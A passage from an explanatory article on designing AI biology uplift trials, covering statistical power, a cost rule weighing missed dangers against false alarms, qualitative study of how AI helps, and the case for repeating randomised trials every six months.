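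Small margins also require very large trials. If 6.6% of people succeeded with or without AI, a trial would need about 10,500 people in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out a gain of one percentage point.

### Weighing a missed danger against a false alarm

Since no affordable trial can rule out every effect that might matter, developers have to decide under uncertainty. The usual 5% significance level and 90% power allow a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and a 10% chance of missing an effect of the size the trial was designed to detect. This treats a false alarm as the worse mistake. OpenAI argues that in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect could be much worse than a false alarm.

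The simplest adjustment is to accept more false alarms. If Active Site had used a one-sided significance level of 20% instead of 5%, its trial's power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would have risen from about 36% to about 67%. But one in five trials of a harmless model would then have produced a false alarm.

A developer can also compare the costs directly. Let q be the probability that a model gives meaningful uplift, M the cost of leaving out safeguards that were needed, and F the cost of adding safeguards that were not. Adding them has the lower expected cost if:

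q × M > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M)

Suppose a developer considers a relative uplift above 2.62 on a typical laboratory task meaningful. Active Site's pooled model gives about a 2.5% probability of an uplift that large. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards when the probability exceeds 4.8%, so it would not add them here. If a missed danger is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 2.0%, so it would. The same evidence can therefore support either decision, and neither requires a statistically significant result.

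The rule makes the disagreement explicit but doesn't settle it, because nobody knows the ratio of the two costs and the probability of an extreme effect depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The calculation also assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevented only half, M would be half as large.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* argues that it is unacceptable to wait for a biological threat event before deciding what safeguards are sufficient. That position does not settle how much evidence from trials should be enough to act on. False alarms also cause harm, including refusals to help legitimate biologists.

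Preparation can reduce those costs. In an article for METR, a member of the Active Site team recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Early use would give developers time to find weaknesses and reduce wrongful refusals of scientific questions. This lowers F in the decision rule, which makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Because filters can take months to develop, starting early also avoids a rush to build them after a trial has found a problem.

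### Studying how AI helps

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies. They believe people's aptitude and motivation vary too much, and the outcome is too hard to measure, for a single verdict to be useful. They recommend recording what happens at each stage of the work, including the number and type of mistakes, how people use the AI, and how they respond when it is wrong.

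During preparations for the pilot, for example, an earlier version of ChatGPT, which accepted video and speech, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A success rate would not have revealed this problem. The error suggests that instructions for specific equipment are a weak point, and that a developer might reduce misuse by having the model refuse to give them.

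They also recommend dividing a task into segments that every participant attempts, even after failing an earlier one. Researchers could then learn about the later segments from everyone, not just the few who would otherwise reach them. Such a study would not measure end-to-end success, but it would show where AI makes a difference.

Rodriguez and colleagues' analysis of the Active Site chat transcripts supports this approach. They traced some of the AI group's difficulties to wrong advice, which success rates alone could not reveal. This finding can help evaluators decide when an old trial no longer applies to newer models.

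Describing how a chatbot helps people can't replace estimating how much it helps, because a study can show the mechanism exactly without showing whether it helps one person in ten or one in a thousand. Developers do have to make yes-or-no decisions, as Anthropic did when it chose stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, although Romero-Severson and colleagues write that regulators and designers do not currently need uplift studies to give an unambiguous yes or no.

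Their rule of thumb for sample size is a treatment group of about one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, so that researchers can detect successful uplift that happens about 1% of the time. But it is unclear why the chance of giving up should match the frequency of successful uplift. With 100 people, there is also a 37% chance of seeing no cases of uplift that happens 1% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 people.

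### The case for repeated trials

A single trial also becomes outdated quickly. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The article for METR therefore proposes separate randomised trials about every six months. Companies would keep using faster tests for each release, and the trials would show whether those tests still predict how much AI helps people.

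Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. According to METR, finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. A team of four spent more than a year of dedicated work on the trial, though later trials could be quicker because the methods now exist. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another AI model is relatively easy.

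Repeating the trial would also help with statistical power. The first trial established how often novices succeed without AI, so researchers can plan the next one from an observed baseline instead of a guess. If four trials of the same size had the same baseline and a true odds ratio of 2, combining them would raise power from about 36% for a single trial to about 80%. In practice the effect would probably change as models improved, so researchers would need to estimate a trend as well as an average.

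Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If AI had no effect, ten independent trials at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Evaluators should therefore combine each new result with the earlier ones, but keep in mind that an increase in the latest trial may reflect a more capable AI model.

METR limits the proposal to releases that companies can at least partly reverse. If a model runs on a company's own servers and a trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. A few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a trial six months after release would come too late.
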